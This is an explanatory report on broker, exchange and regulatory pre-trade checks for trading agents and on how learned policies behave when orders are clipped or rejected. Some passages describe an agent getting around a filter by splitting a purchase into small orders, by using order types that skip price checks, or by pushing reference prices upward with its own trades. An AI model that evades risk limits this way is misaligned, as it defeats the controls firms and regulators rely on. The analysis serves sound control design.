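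Some firms had set thresholds that did not suit their business, or could not show why their thresholds were reasonable. A threshold that is too high may offer little protection. The faulty algorithm in the SEC's example sends $6 million of orders a second. A $50 million credit threshold would stop it after about eight seconds, and a $100,000 threshold after 16 orders, or about 16 milliseconds. FINRA also criticised firms for ignoring liquidity, meaning how many shares are available to trade and how quickly new orders replace those that have filled. An order for 1,000 shares may have no visible effect on a large company's share price but move a small company's sharply.

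Other firms left some order types out of their price checks. FINRA's examples include limit-on-close orders, which trade only at the market's close, and market-maker peg orders, whose prices follow the market automatically. A firm might exclude such orders because their prices often trigger false alarms. But a learned policy that can choose between order types can then send some orders with no price check at the broker, even if it wasn't designed to avoid the check.

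FINRA also found firms relying on several separate control systems without considering them together. If an agent can reach the market through two gateways and each allows $100,000, its real limit is $200,000. FINRA's own example is a customer who sends messages through several connections, where the number on each may be normal but the total is excessive. SEC staff had said in 2014 that brokers with separate systems must coordinate them.

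FINRA also found firms without adequate procedures for approving temporary increases in credit thresholds, recording the reasons and restoring the original figure. Suppose a broker raises a customer's threshold from $100,000 to $500,000 for the morning to allow one unusually large trade. If nobody lowers it again, the customer's agent can build up five times the intended exposure that afternoon. FINRA's *Market Access*, from its 2021 report, had already described the same problem.

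FINRA's chapter also lists practices it considers effective. For temporary increases, firms use a set process for requesting, approving and recording each change, and they check that any automatic reset works. For soft blocks, staff follow written procedures to review each held order and record why they release it. A supervisor reviews those reasons separately. The firm uses the results to judge whether its controls work. If staff release nearly every held order, for example, the threshold may be too low or the reviews too superficial.

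To prevent errors, FINRA suggests adjusting checks to the product and order type and applying them to all orders in every trading session. A broker can compare an order's size with the stock's average daily volume. If the current best prices are unavailable, it can use a backup reference price, such as the last trade or the previous day's close. Firms should test their hard blocks regularly to confirm that they stop orders.

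One of these practices deals with large orders that a program splits into smaller ones. If the gateway compares each small order with the latest price, the agent's own purchases can raise the reference price. Suppose a share starts at $50, and each order is priced 3% above the last trade and moves the price to that level. The first four orders are priced at $51.50, $53.05, $54.64 and $56.28. All of them pass a 10% check against the latest price, as would any later orders priced the same way. FINRA suggests using the price at the time of the first small order as a benchmark for the whole series. The limit then stays at $55, and the check stops the fourth order.

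### What the broker cannot tell from an order

The gateway does not receive the agent's reasons for an order. Suppose one agent buys 800 shares because of a sound forecast, and another buys 800 because its data feed has confused two companies. The two messages can be identical, and both orders may be within every limit. A broker that knows the customer's usual trading might catch the mistaken order if it is unusual, but not if the agent often buys 800 shares.

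The gateway also has no information about the agent's future orders, so it has no basis for blocking the first part of a purchase that the agent has split into small orders. The credit threshold in the table would let the agent reach 2,000 shares, twice the internal limit in the opening example. The broker could also set a position limit of 1,000 shares, but it would need to know that the customer wanted one. The Market Access Rule mainly addresses the broker's exposure and legal duties, and a loss that ruins a trading strategy may be small for the broker.

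The check also leaves out the customer's activity at other brokers, because the rule requires each broker to total only the trading that goes through it. A firm with a $100,000 credit threshold at each of three brokers can therefore have $300,000 of exposure without exceeding any of them. If the firm wants a lower overall limit, it has to enforce one in its own order system.

A similar problem arises when a small broker sends its customers' orders through a larger one. The larger broker must set a credit threshold for the small broker, but not for each of that broker's customers. One customer's agent could therefore use most of the threshold and cause the larger broker to reject orders from the small broker's other customers. The SEC's staff say the larger broker may ask for assurances that the small broker has limits for its customers.

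### Firm-level checks in the EU and the UK

In the European Union, Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to run their own pre-trade checks. The article specifies these checks in more detail than the US rule does. They include price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and a cap on the number of messages. Firms must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat the same strategy before the system disables it until a designated employee restarts it. A firm can send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. The UK kept the same requirements in domestic law when it left the EU, but its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has been moving inherited EU rules into its own rulebook, so the wording may now differ. For a learned policy,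 the main difference from the United States is that these duties fall on the firm running the algorithm, even if it does not act as a broker for others.

### Proposed changes in 2026

On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed a small change to the Market Access Rule as part of a larger reform of how US stock exchanges work together. The main proposal would abolish Rule 611, which requires exchanges and other trading venues to have procedures to prevent trades at worse prices than the best ones displayed elsewhere. To comply, an exchange may use a broker to forward an order to another exchange with a better price. The Market Access Rule exempts that broker from most of the checks it requires, because the order has already passed another broker's checks. The forwarding broker must still check for pricing, size and duplication errors.

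If the SEC repeals Rule 611, this exemption would no longer have a purpose for shares, and the SEC would remove it for them. It would remain for options, which have a separate system for protecting the best prices. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) lists the change among the proposal's conforming amendments, the adjustments to other rules that follow from the main reform. The thresholds and checks that apply to an agent's own broker would stay the same.

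The reform could still affect one of the legal checks. Brokers can currently mark an order as an "intermarket sweep order", which lets an exchange fill it without looking for better prices elsewhere. To use this label, the broker must meet certain conditions, such as sending other orders to the exchanges with better prices. The SEC would abolish the label's definition along with Rule 611, so brokers would no longer have those conditions to check under the Market Access Rule.

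The SEC took comments on the proposal until August 17, 2026 (Sidley, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*, 2026). In October, Lyudvig reported that changes could come in early 2027 (*SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, 2026).

FINRA has started advising brokers on AI agents. In its 2027 oversight report, published on December 7, 2026, it suggests that firms give agents only narrow access to their systems and keep them away from trading, payments and account changes (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). It also recommends detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. This advice seems to concern agents that brokers use in their own operations, not those that customers connect to their accounts. These suggestions do not change the Market Access Rule, so a broker that lets an agent trade must still put the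 agent's orders through the required checks.

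## Price collars and other checks at the exchange

The broker gateway in the last example accepts prices within 10% of the market, so it passes an order to buy 400 shares at $53 when the share trades at $50. The exchange in the opening example rejects the same order because its collar is 5% either side of $50. Such mismatches occur in practice, and FINRA has criticised brokers for setting their own limits without considering the exchanges' price thresholds.

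### How a collar works

A collar needs a reference price R and a width. If the width is a percentage p, the limits are

lower = R × (1 − p) and upper = R × (1 + p).

With R = $50 and p = 5%, the range runs from $47.50 to $52.50, so it includes an order to buy at $51 but not one at $53. Some exchanges use a fixed amount instead of a percentage, often a number of ticks (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). If the tick is one cent, 250 ticks on either side of R gives the same range.

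The reference price can be the last trade, the best current quote, an average of recent trades or the previous day's close. This choice determines how closely the collar follows the market. A collar around the last trade can move many times a second, while one around the previous close stays fixed all day.

Exchanges also differ in how they handle an order outside the range. An exchange can reject the order at $53 or reprice it to $52.50. A repriced order is live at a price the policy did not choose, so the firm's order system has to record the new price. An exchange can also cancel part of an order. If an agent sends a market order for 1,500 shares and sellers offer only 900 within the range, the exchange might fill 900 and cancel the other 600. Or it can hold an order until the market moves or trading resumes, in which case the firm must keep counting it as open.

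In the opening example, the exchange rejected any price outside the range, but many real price checks apply only to buy orders priced too high and sell orders priced too low. An order to buy at $40 does no immediate harm when the share trades at $50, because it waits.

### Price protection at the New York Stock Exchange group

The exchanges in the New York Stock Exchange group have a check called Limit Order Price Protection. It compares a buy order with the national best offer, the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell the share on any US exchange. As a notice in the Federal Register (2022) describes the rule, the exchange rejects a limit order to buy if

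order price ≥ best offer + the greater of $0.15 and p × best offer.

For a sell order, the exchange subtracts the same kind of margin from the national best bid, the highest price any buyer is offering. The percentage p is 10% for reference prices up to $25 and 5% from $25.01 to $50, according to a filing reproduced by Justia (2024).

If the best offer is $50, the margin is $2.50, so the exchange accepts an order to buy at $51 and rejects any at $52.50 or more. The 15-cent minimum matters only for very cheap shares. If the best offer is $1, 10% would be 10 cents, so the exchange uses 15 cents and rejects orders to buy at $1.15 or more.

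The exchange used to skip the check on buy orders when nobody was offering to sell, because there was no best offer to compare them with. An agent could then have bid any price. In a filing published in the Federal Register (2024), one of the group's exchanges proposed comparing these orders with that day's last trade of at least one round lot (usually 100 shares), or with the previous day's official close if there was no such trade. NYSE American, another exchange in the group, had already filed the same change with immediate effect.

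### Price banding at CME

CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges, uses a fixed amount for each product. CME Group's *GCC Price Banding* explains that its trading platform rejects bids more than this amount above the reference price and offers more than this amount below it. The platform recalculates these limits whenever the reference price changes.

The reference price depends on the time of day. Before the market opens, it is the contract's settlement price, an official price the exchange uses to value positions. Once enough orders have arrived to estimate the opening price, the platform uses that estimate instead. During trading hours, the reference can be the last trade, the best bid or offer, or a theoretical price.

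Suppose a futures contract last traded at 5,000 points and the fixed amount is 50 points. The platform rejects a bid at 5,060. If the contract then trades at 5,040 and that price becomes the reference, the highest acceptable bid rises to 5,090, and the same bid at 5,060 passes. An agent that resends the rejected order a minute later may therefore have it filled.

CME employees watch the bands through the day and adjust them when necessary, according to CME Group's *Limits and Banding*. Some products also have daily price limits, which take precedence over the bands.

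### The Limit Up-Limit Down plan

An exchange's own price protection applies only to orders sent to that exchange, but the Limit Up-Limit Down plan (LULD) sets price bands for the whole US stock market. The US stock exchanges and FINRA run the plan jointly. They filed it in 2011 in response to the 2010 flash crash, and the SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019.

The LULD plan covers every venue that trades the shares, including those run by brokers, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). This should include wholesalers that fill retail orders from their own accounts. So a retail agent's order may avoid the exchange's own price protection but still have to trade within the LULD bands.

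Two data processors, which collect trades and quotes from all the venues, calculate the bands with the percentage formula above. The width depends on the share's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000, two indexes of large US companies, and some exchange-traded products (funds and similar products that trade like shares). Tier 2 contains nearly all other listed shares. These are the current widths:

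| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | The lesser of $0.15 and 75% | The lesser of $0.15 and 75% |

In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the price bands double in width for Tier 1 shares and the cheapest Tier 2 shares. A $50 Tier 1 share has bands at $47.50 and $52.50 for most of the day and at $45 and $55 near the close.

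The reference price is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan's website, the processors update it after 30 seconds only if the new average is at least 1% away from the current reference. If the reference is $50, a rise in the average to $50.40 leaves the bands unchanged, but a rise to $50.60 moves them to $48.07 and $53.13.

These bands limit the price of a trade, whereas Limit Order Price Protection limits the price written on the order. Suppose a seller is offering 400 shares at $50 and the agent bids $53 for 400. The order would trade at $50, well inside the bands, but the New York exchanges would reject it because of its $53 limit. If the lowest offer were $53 instead, the bands would prevent the trade on every venue, and each venue's own rules would determine whether it reprices or cancels the order.

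If the best bid rises to the upper band of $52.50 and nobody sells at that price, the share enters a limit state, and traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the bids at the band. If any remain, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute trading pause, which it can extend by another five minutes. The same happens if the best offer falls to the lower band and nobody buys at that price. After a pause, trading restarts with an auction on the listing exchange, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. The FAQ adds that a single bid for less than a round lot cannot start a limit state, because it doesn't count towards the national best bid.

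A trading pause gives people time to find out why the price moved. It also stops an agent from selling shares it already holds, so a firm whose agent has just bought too much may have to wait to sell the excess.

Limit states are common, though most are short. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) reports 97,195 limit states and 10,763 trading pauses in 2025, or about one pause for every nine limit states. About 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of the securities covered. A trading agent that trades shares of smaller companies will therefore encounter pauses much more often than one that trades only S&P 500 stocks.

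The committee also counted more than a million straddle states, in which either the best bid or the best offer is outside the bands and the other is inside. For example, the best offer might be $50 while the best bid is $47.40, just below the lower band. Nobody can sell to that bid, but trading in the share does not pause automatically. The listing exchange can declare a pause if trading looks abnormal.

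### Bands for overnight trading

Until recently, LULD applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern Time. Major US exchanges planned to begin overnight trading late on December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) provides temporary price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which were expected to start the same day.

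The overnight bands use two reference prices, the official close and the last round-lot trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $50 and its last round-lot trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $51, its bands are $40 and $61.20 all night. For shares that close at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from its reference price.

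Trading does not pause automatically when a share's price reaches an overnight band. The listing exchange may choose to halt trading, for instance if traders keep placing orders outside the bands. A halt lasts for the rest of the night. The exchanges intend to replace this arrangement later with one closer to the daytime plan.

The plan still has no bands between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m., or between 4 p.m. and 9 p.m. The exchanges ended the overnight bands at 4 a.m. because companies often publish results before the market opens, and prices may need to move a long way. An agent that trades around the clock will face several sets of price limits in a day, and for some hours only the checks by its broker and the individual venue will apply.

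### Risk tools for an exchange's members

No trader can opt out of LULD bands or choose a different width. Many exchanges also offer risk tools that each member can adjust for its own orders. The members are brokers, so a customer with a trading agent normally has to ask its broker to change a setting.

MIAX Pearl Equities, a US stock exchange, for example, limits the size of each order. A member can choose any limit from 1 to 1,000,000 shares and set different limits for different connections or trading identifiers. If the member sets no limit, the exchange applies a default of 25,000 shares, according to MIAX (2023). The limit also covers changes to an existing order, so an agent cannot get around it by placing a small order, then enlarging it.

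An order for 1,500 shares is well under the default maximum, so the exchange accepts it. If the broker gives the agent its own connection and sets the maximum there to 500, the exchange rejects that order but still accepts three orders for 500 shares each. The setting applies only at that exchange, so the broker must repeat it at every other exchange the agent can reach.

Some exchanges also let members cap the total value of their orders or use a kill switch, which cancels a member's open orders and blocks new ones. These tools come closer to a position limit than a collar does, but each covers only the activity on its own exchange. Brokers sometimes use them for part of their own checks, but the brokers remain responsible for the limits.

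### Duties of trading venues in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU trading venues to block orders that breach price collars or limits on order value or volume, and to have mechanisms that halt or constrain trading when prices move sharply. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, published a draft replacement in its *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025). Under the draft, a venue that runs an order book could manage sharp moves with either trading halts or price collars, but would still need separate collars to reject erroneous orders. It would have to use both a static reference price, which stays fixed for a period, and a dynamic one, which follows recent trading, unless it showed its national regulator that one was enough. It would also have to review its method for setting the limits at least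 once a year. The 2017 regulation was still in force in September 2026 and applies until a replacement takes effect.

### What a collar lets through

A collar checks only the price, so it allows an order for 1,500 shares at $50, as in the opening example. It also doesn't stop a position from growing. If a faulty agent buys 500 shares at about $50 every ten minutes, the collar allows every order, and after five hours the agent holds 15,000 shares worth about $750,000.

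A poor price can also fall inside the range. If an agent misreads a forecast and buys 400 shares at $52 when they are worth $50 each, a 5% collar allows the trade and the agent loses $800.

An agent's own orders can move the exchange's reference price, just as they can move the broker's. At CME, the bands follow the last price up or down, as CME Group's *What are Price Limits and Price Banding?* explains, so each trade at a higher price can allow a higher bid. At the New York exchanges, if an agent buys all the shares at the best offer, a higher offer becomes the reference for its next order.

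The five-minute average in LULD slows this but does not prevent it. Suppose a $50 Tier 1 share rises by 50 cents a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The average trails the current price by about $1.25, and the 1% rule for updates can add another 50 or 60 cents. The price therefore stays within about 3.5% of the reference and does not reach the 5% band. After 20 minutes the share trades at $60, a price at which no venue could have executed a trade at the start. One agent would need a great deal of money to move a large company's shares this far, but could need far less for a thinly traded Tier 2 share, where the band is usually 10%.

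A fixed reference price limits this kind of drift. The overnight bands in the earlier example stop trades above $61.20, however many small steps the price takes. CME's daily limits and the static references in the EU draft work the same way. None of them restricts how many shares an agent can buy inside the range.

### Why the exchange cannot judge whether an order suits the firm

An exchange can't tell from an order how much the customer can afford to lose, so it can't judge whether the order is too risky for that customer. A purchase of 1,500 shares at $50 costs $75,000, which is trivial for a pension fund but nearly all of an $80,000 account.

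An order's effect on risk also depends on what the firm already holds. If a firm has sold 1,500 borrowed shares, which it must eventually buy back, an order to buy 1,500 closes that position and reduces its risk. The same order creates a new risk for a firm with no position and adds to the existing risk of a firm that already holds 10,000 shares. A firm may also be buying the shares to offset options it has sold on another exchange. If the stock exchange blocked every purchase of 1,500 shares as too large, it would sometimes prevent a firm from reducing its risk.

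More data would help only partly. An exchange with a complete record of a firm's positions would still need to know how much risk the firm had decided to take and what the agent was supposed to do. A member can express some of this through a setting such as a 500-share maximum, but the exchange is then enforcing a number that someone else chose.

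## Why a policy checked only from outside keeps sending orders that are rejected

A check at the broker or the exchange stops an order without changing the policy that proposed it. In live trading the policy's weights are usually frozen, so it cannot learn from a rejection. It can learn from the check if the developers train it with the check in place, but how much it learns depends on the learning algorithm and on whether the check rejects oversized orders or shrinks them.

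### Rejections when the weights are frozen

A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation. Suppose such a policy proposes buying 1,500 shares and the broker's cap is 1,000. The broker rejects the order, so the position stays at zero. If the market has not moved and the observation contains no record of the rejection, the policy receives the same observation again and sends the same order. If the policy makes one decision a second, the broker rejects 60 orders a minute.

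The policy keeps proposing the rejected order until something in its observation, such as a price or a forecast, changes enough to change its action. If the observation includes the time left, it changes a little at every step, but that may not help, because a policy that learned to finish buying by the end of the day may propose even larger orders as time runs out.

Other policies choose at random according to their probabilities, and sooner or later they pick something allowed. Let q be the total probability of all the orders the check would block. The chance of exactly k rejections before the first allowed action is qᵏ(1 − q), so the average number of rejections is

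0·(1 − q) + 1·q(1 − q) + 2·q²(1 − q) + … = q / (1 − q).

This gives 1 rejection when q is 0.5, 9 when q is 0.9 and 99 when q is 0.99. When q is 0.9, the policy has a 12% chance of sending at least 20 blocked orders in a row.

The formula assumes that q and the limit stay the same and that each choice is an independent draw, which is reasonable while the observation does not change. Choosing an allowed action does not necessarily end the rejections, because "hold" counts as an allowed action. After a hold, the policy may receive the same observation and start sending rejected orders again.

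The same algebra shows how this compares with an action mask. The chance that the first allowed action is a particular action a is

π(a) + q·π(a) + q²·π(a) + … = π(a) / (1 − q),

which is exactly the probability that a mask would give it. Suppose a policy gives 90% to buying 1,500 shares, 5% to buying 500, 3% to holding and 2% to selling 500. With a mask, it buys 500 half the time, holds 30% of the time and sells 20% of the time. With only the broker's check, it ends up making the same choices in the same proportions, after an average of nine rejections. A deterministic policy never gets that far.

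Developers can add the result of the last order to the observation, but in a simulator that never rejects orders, this input is always zero. Its weights then receive no gradient and may keep their random initial values. When a real order is first rejected, the input becomes nonzero and has an arbitrary effect on the next order.

A language-model agent has an advantage here because it can read a message such as "maximum order size exceeded" and send a smaller order, with no change to its weights. But the tool that places the order has to pass the message on, because a model that receives only "error" may well try the same order again. Zhu and colleagues' limit of three retries stops such a loop whatever the model does. A firm's order system can apply a similar rule to any policy, for example by suspending an agent after five rejections in a row.

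### What a policy learns from clipping and from rejection

During training, the check affects the rewards the policy receives. A check that cuts an order for 1,500 shares to 1,000 clips it, which is the simplest form of projection. Rejection is closer to what Krasowski and colleagues call action replacement with a fail-safe action. The system replaces every forbidden action with the same one, which in trading is to send no order.

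Suppose the limit is 1,000 shares per order and each share bought earns 10 cents on average, so an order for 500 shares earns $50 and one for 1,000 earns $100. Orders for 1,001, 1,500 and 50,000 shares all earn $100 if they are clipped to the limit, and nothing if they are rejected.

Suppose also that the training software adds random noise with a standard deviation of 100 shares to each proposal. The table shows how much the average profit per order changes if the policy raises its average proposal by one share. Training raises the average proposal where this figure is positive and lowers it where the figure is negative.

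| Average proposal | Clipping at 1,000 | Rejection above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 shares | +10.0 cents | +10.0 cents |
| 900 shares | +8.4 cents | −15.8 cents |
| 1,100 shares | +1.6 cents | −22.6 cents |
| 1,300 shares | +0.01 cents | −0.4 cents |
| 1,500 shares | 0.00 cents | 0.00 cents |

When oversized orders are clipped to the cap, training pushes the policy's average proposal above it. If the cap and the average are both 1,000 shares, noise puts half of the orders below the cap, where they earn less. Raising the average makes these smaller orders rarer, and nothing in training lowers it again. The overshoot does no harm while orders are clipped, but if the firm later connects the same policy to a gateway that rejects oversized orders, nearly every order will fail.

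When orders over the 1,000-share cap are rejected, the policy's average proposal settles at about 830 shares, where the gain from larger orders balances the risk of losing the trade. The noise still pushes about one proposal in 22 over the cap, but those rejections stop if the developers turn the noise off for live trading. A policy that starts at an average of 1,500 shares learns almost nothing, because only about one proposal in 3.5 million would fall below the cap by chance, and a rejected order for 1,001 shares earns the same reward as one for 50,000. An agent that chooses from a short list of order sizes learns more easily because it soon tries the smaller order at random.

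A rejected order also has the same effect as doing nothing. When the forecast is poor and the best action is to hold, a rejected order for 1,500 shares gets the same zero reward as holding, so training does not favor holding. This probably contributed to the nearly 200 invalid choices per game that Huang and Ontañón found when such choices carried no penalty. The usual remedy is a small penalty for each rejected order.

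Some evidence from robotics suggests that a policy keeps proposing more forbidden actions under clipping than under replacement. In Krasowski and colleagues' simulated drone task, when neither method used a penalty, projection had to correct a larger share of actions than replacement and earned less reward. However, their main tests replaced a forbidden action with a random safe one, which is only loosely similar to rejecting an order.

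### Action aliasing and the flat critic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses the term action aliasing for the case in which many forbidden proposals lead to the same executed action. The paper considers convex sets of allowed actions, where any mixture of two allowed actions is also allowed. Projection moves a forbidden proposal to the nearest point on the set's boundary, so all proposals outside the set on the same line perpendicular to the boundary end at the same point, with the same reward and the same next state.

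In the earlier example of two stocks with a total cap of $50,000, projection turns $60,000 of stock A and $20,000 of B into $45,000 and $5,000. It gives the same result for $50,000 and $10,000, or for $65,000 and $25,000. The reward can still show whether a different mix of A and B would earn more, but not how far the proposal exceeded the cap. With separate caps of 500 shares in each stock, the learner also loses information about the mix when a proposal exceeds both caps, because projection turns every such proposal into 500 shares of each.

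This matters particularly for actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future reward q(x, u) of taking action u in state x. In the methods most exposed to aliasing, training moves the actor's output in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. Markgraf and colleagues prove that if projection turns a forbidden action uᵉ into the boundary action uᵇ, then

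q(x, uᵉ) = q(x, uᵇ).

An accurate critic therefore assigns the same value to every action on the line from the boundary outwards, so the actor gets no gradient back towards the allowed actions. Markgraf and colleagues call this problem a flat-lining critic. Rejection has a similar effect, but the critic is then flat across the entire forbidden region, because every order in it leads to no trade.

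A simulated drone task illustrates the problem. At a single fixed state, a critic was trained on random actions, and a policy was then updated 50 times. The policy's proposed actions never reached the allowed set, and even after projection, the executed action was worse than the best allowed one.

In practice, a critic is only approximately flat outside the allowed set, and its errors can help. If it has learned that reward falls towards the edge of the set, it may extend that slope slightly beyond the edge, which pushes proposals back inside. This works in the drone task because the best action is usually well inside the set. In trading, expected profit often rises with order size up to the cap, so the same kind of error would probably push proposals further out.

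Making the projection the policy's last layer does not solve the problem. Training must then calculate how the executed order changes when the raw output changes. If the raw output is 1,500 shares and the cap is 1,000, a small change in the raw output leaves the executed order at 1,000, so the gradient in that direction is zero however inaccurate the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues compared projection outside the policy with projection inside it on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With a deterministic policy, projection outside did clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. For a common type of random policy, they proved that every training update is identical in both arrangements, so moving the same projection from a filter into the policy would not change what the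 underlying network learns.

Their results also show that aliasing need not ruin performance. The best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements, and the versions with an outside filter trained without convergence problems. A policy can trade well even when most of the orders it proposes are still over the limit and the filter has to clip them.

### Why the learning algorithm matters

When the executed action differs from the proposed one, the training software can credit the reward to either. Suppose the policy proposes buying 1,500 shares, the filter cuts the order to 1,000 and the trade earns $100. Crediting the $100 to the proposal teaches the policy that proposing 1,500 is as good as proposing 1,000. If the software instead credits the executed trade, the record is accurate, but the policy learns nothing about proposing 1,500. When the broker rejects an order, this second method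 records only that holding earned nothing.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied which policies different algorithms learn in this situation. They add a rule to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem that gives the probability of each executed action, depending on the state and the policy. A broker's hard block is one such rule. Two of their results concern objectives that favor the same policies in an ordinary problem but can favor different ones when actions are modified.

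One objective is to maximise the total reward the agent receives. Evolution strategies, for example, test many slightly different versions of a policy and move towards the ones with the highest totals. They don't require a record of which action the policy proposed or which one the system executed. If one version keeps proposing 1,500 shares and earns nothing, while another buys 500 and makes a profit, training moves towards the second. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the problem with the modification included.

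A policy that takes the filter into account may still send orders that are rejected. If a rejected order carries no penalty, sending one can be as good as holding, so an optimal policy may do either. The policy may also find a way around the filter. If it earns more from 1,500 shares than from 1,000, it has a reason to split the purchase into three orders of 500.

Q-learning, in which the agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward, has a different objective. It looks for estimates that satisfy

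Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on future reward. The filter does not appear anywhere in this equation. The maximum runs over every action, including those the filter would block, and Q(s, a) is the value of executing a, not of proposing it. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solution is the optimal policy for the problem without a filter. In the trading example, that policy proposes 1,500 shares whenever 1,500 would be the best order to execute, even if the broker will always reject it.

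They also prove that Q-learning reaches this solution in the long run if it updates the estimate for the executed action. The proof assumes that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. A hard block prevents this because the agent can never execute an order for 1,500 shares. Random exploration does not help, since the broker also rejects orders the agent proposes at random. The theorem therefore does not show what Q-learning will do behind a hard block.

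A simple version of the agent stores one estimate for each action in each state. Suppose that, ignoring later rewards, holding earns nothing, buying 500 shares earns $50, and orders for 1,500 shares are rejected. If every estimate starts at $100, the agent gradually corrects its estimates for holding and buying 500. The estimate for buying 1,500 stays at $100 because the software records each rejection as a hold, so the agent soon proposes 1,500 shares nearly every time. If every estimate instead starts at zero, an equally arbitrary choice, the agent settles on buying 500.

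A neural network's estimate for 1,500 shares depends on what it has learned from other orders. If 500 shares earn $50 and 1,000 earn $100, the network may extrapolate to about $150 for 1,500 and propose the blocked order. This is again the unfiltered solution, although no theorem guarantees that the network will reach it.

If the software instead records the proposed action, the algorithm treats the check as part of the environment. An order for 1,500 then earns zero, and Q-learning can learn to prefer 500. A single line of training code can therefore determine whether an agent learns about the limit. Neither choice is always better. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone tests, recording the executed action improved results with projection and worsened them with replacement.

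Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs assume a finite number of states and unlimited training time. They indicate which policy each algorithm tends towards, but a neural network trained on market data may learn a different one.

### Loops in real markets

Trading programs have repeatedly sent the same or similar orders in real markets. The cases found all involve conventional programs with faults or unsuitable rules, not learned policies, so they provide little evidence about how often learned policies repeat orders this way.

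The closest match to a rejection loop occurred at Credit Suisse on November 14, 2007. From about 3:40 p.m., one of the bank's algorithms sent the New York Stock Exchange hundreds of thousands of requests to cancel and replace orders. The algorithm had generated those orders but never sent them, so the exchange had nothing to cancel or replace and rejected the requests. IEEE Spectrum's *Stock Exchanges at Risk from Rogue Trading Algorithms* quotes the exchange's finding that Credit Suisse did not know about the rejections until the exchange told it the next day. The Trade's *NYSE raps Credit Suisse over rogue prop desk algo* traces the fault to a new feature that let users change their orders' limit prices. The exchange fined the bank $150,000.

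In other cases, programs repeated orders because they received no reply. On August 16, 2013, a system at the Chinese broker Everbright Securities generated 26,082 buy orders within two seconds. The system resent orders if it received no feedback within 150 seconds, an Everbright executive told Caixin in *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013). The trading desk had a limit of 80 million yuan that day, but no part of its system enforced it. The orders came to 23.4 billion yuan, of which 7.27 billion traded, according to the Chinese regulator's statement in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. A working limit would have rejected most of the orders that traded.

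The Swiss bank UBS had a similar problem when Facebook's shares began trading in May 2012. The Nasdaq exchange failed to deliver confirmations for tens of thousands of trades. UBS (2012) explained in a letter to the SEC that its systems had entered multiple orders before the confirmations arrived. The bank ended up with far more shares than it intended and lost more than $350 million.

In August 2012, a faulty router at the American broker Knight Capital could not detect when orders had been filled. The SEC found that the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

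In the last three cases, markets accepted many of the repeated orders, so the losses came from unwanted trades. Like a frozen policy, these programs sent each order regardless of what had happened to the last one. Programs that don't learn can also get into such a loop, but with a learned policy, a programmer may find it harder to predict which observations will start one.

### What rejections cost

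The direct cost of a rejected order is the profit lost when a trade is delayed or missed. Suppose an agent could earn 10 cents a share by buying 500 shares immediately, but first sends nine orders that are blocked, one per second. If the price rises by 5 cents in those nine seconds, the profit falls from $50 to $25. A deterministic policy may miss the trade altogether.

Rejecting an order can also be unsafe. If an agent holds 1,500 shares and tries to sell them all in one order, a gateway with a 1,000-share cap rejects the order and the agent keeps the full position. While it keeps sending the same order, it loses $1,500 for every $1 the price falls. Clipping the order to the cap would have sold 1,000 shares at once. Krasowski and colleagues' guarantees require the replacement action to be safe in the current state, and sending no order is not safe when the danger comes from a position the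 firm already holds.

Rejected messages can also count towards message limits at the broker or exchange and delay useful messages, including cancellations. The requests from Credit Suisse contributed to queues in about 975 securities and delayed the close at five trading posts, the last of which closed at 4:27 p.m. instead of 4:00. In a separate case, a malfunctioning Credit Suisse system produced 88% of all messages in a futures contract for 90 minutes. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2015) states that the bank knew about the malfunction immediately but turned the system off only after the exchange contacted it.

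Frequent rejections can also make staff less likely to notice an important one. On the day of Knight Capital's failure, the firm's system sent employees 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the firm had not designed the emails as alerts and that staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

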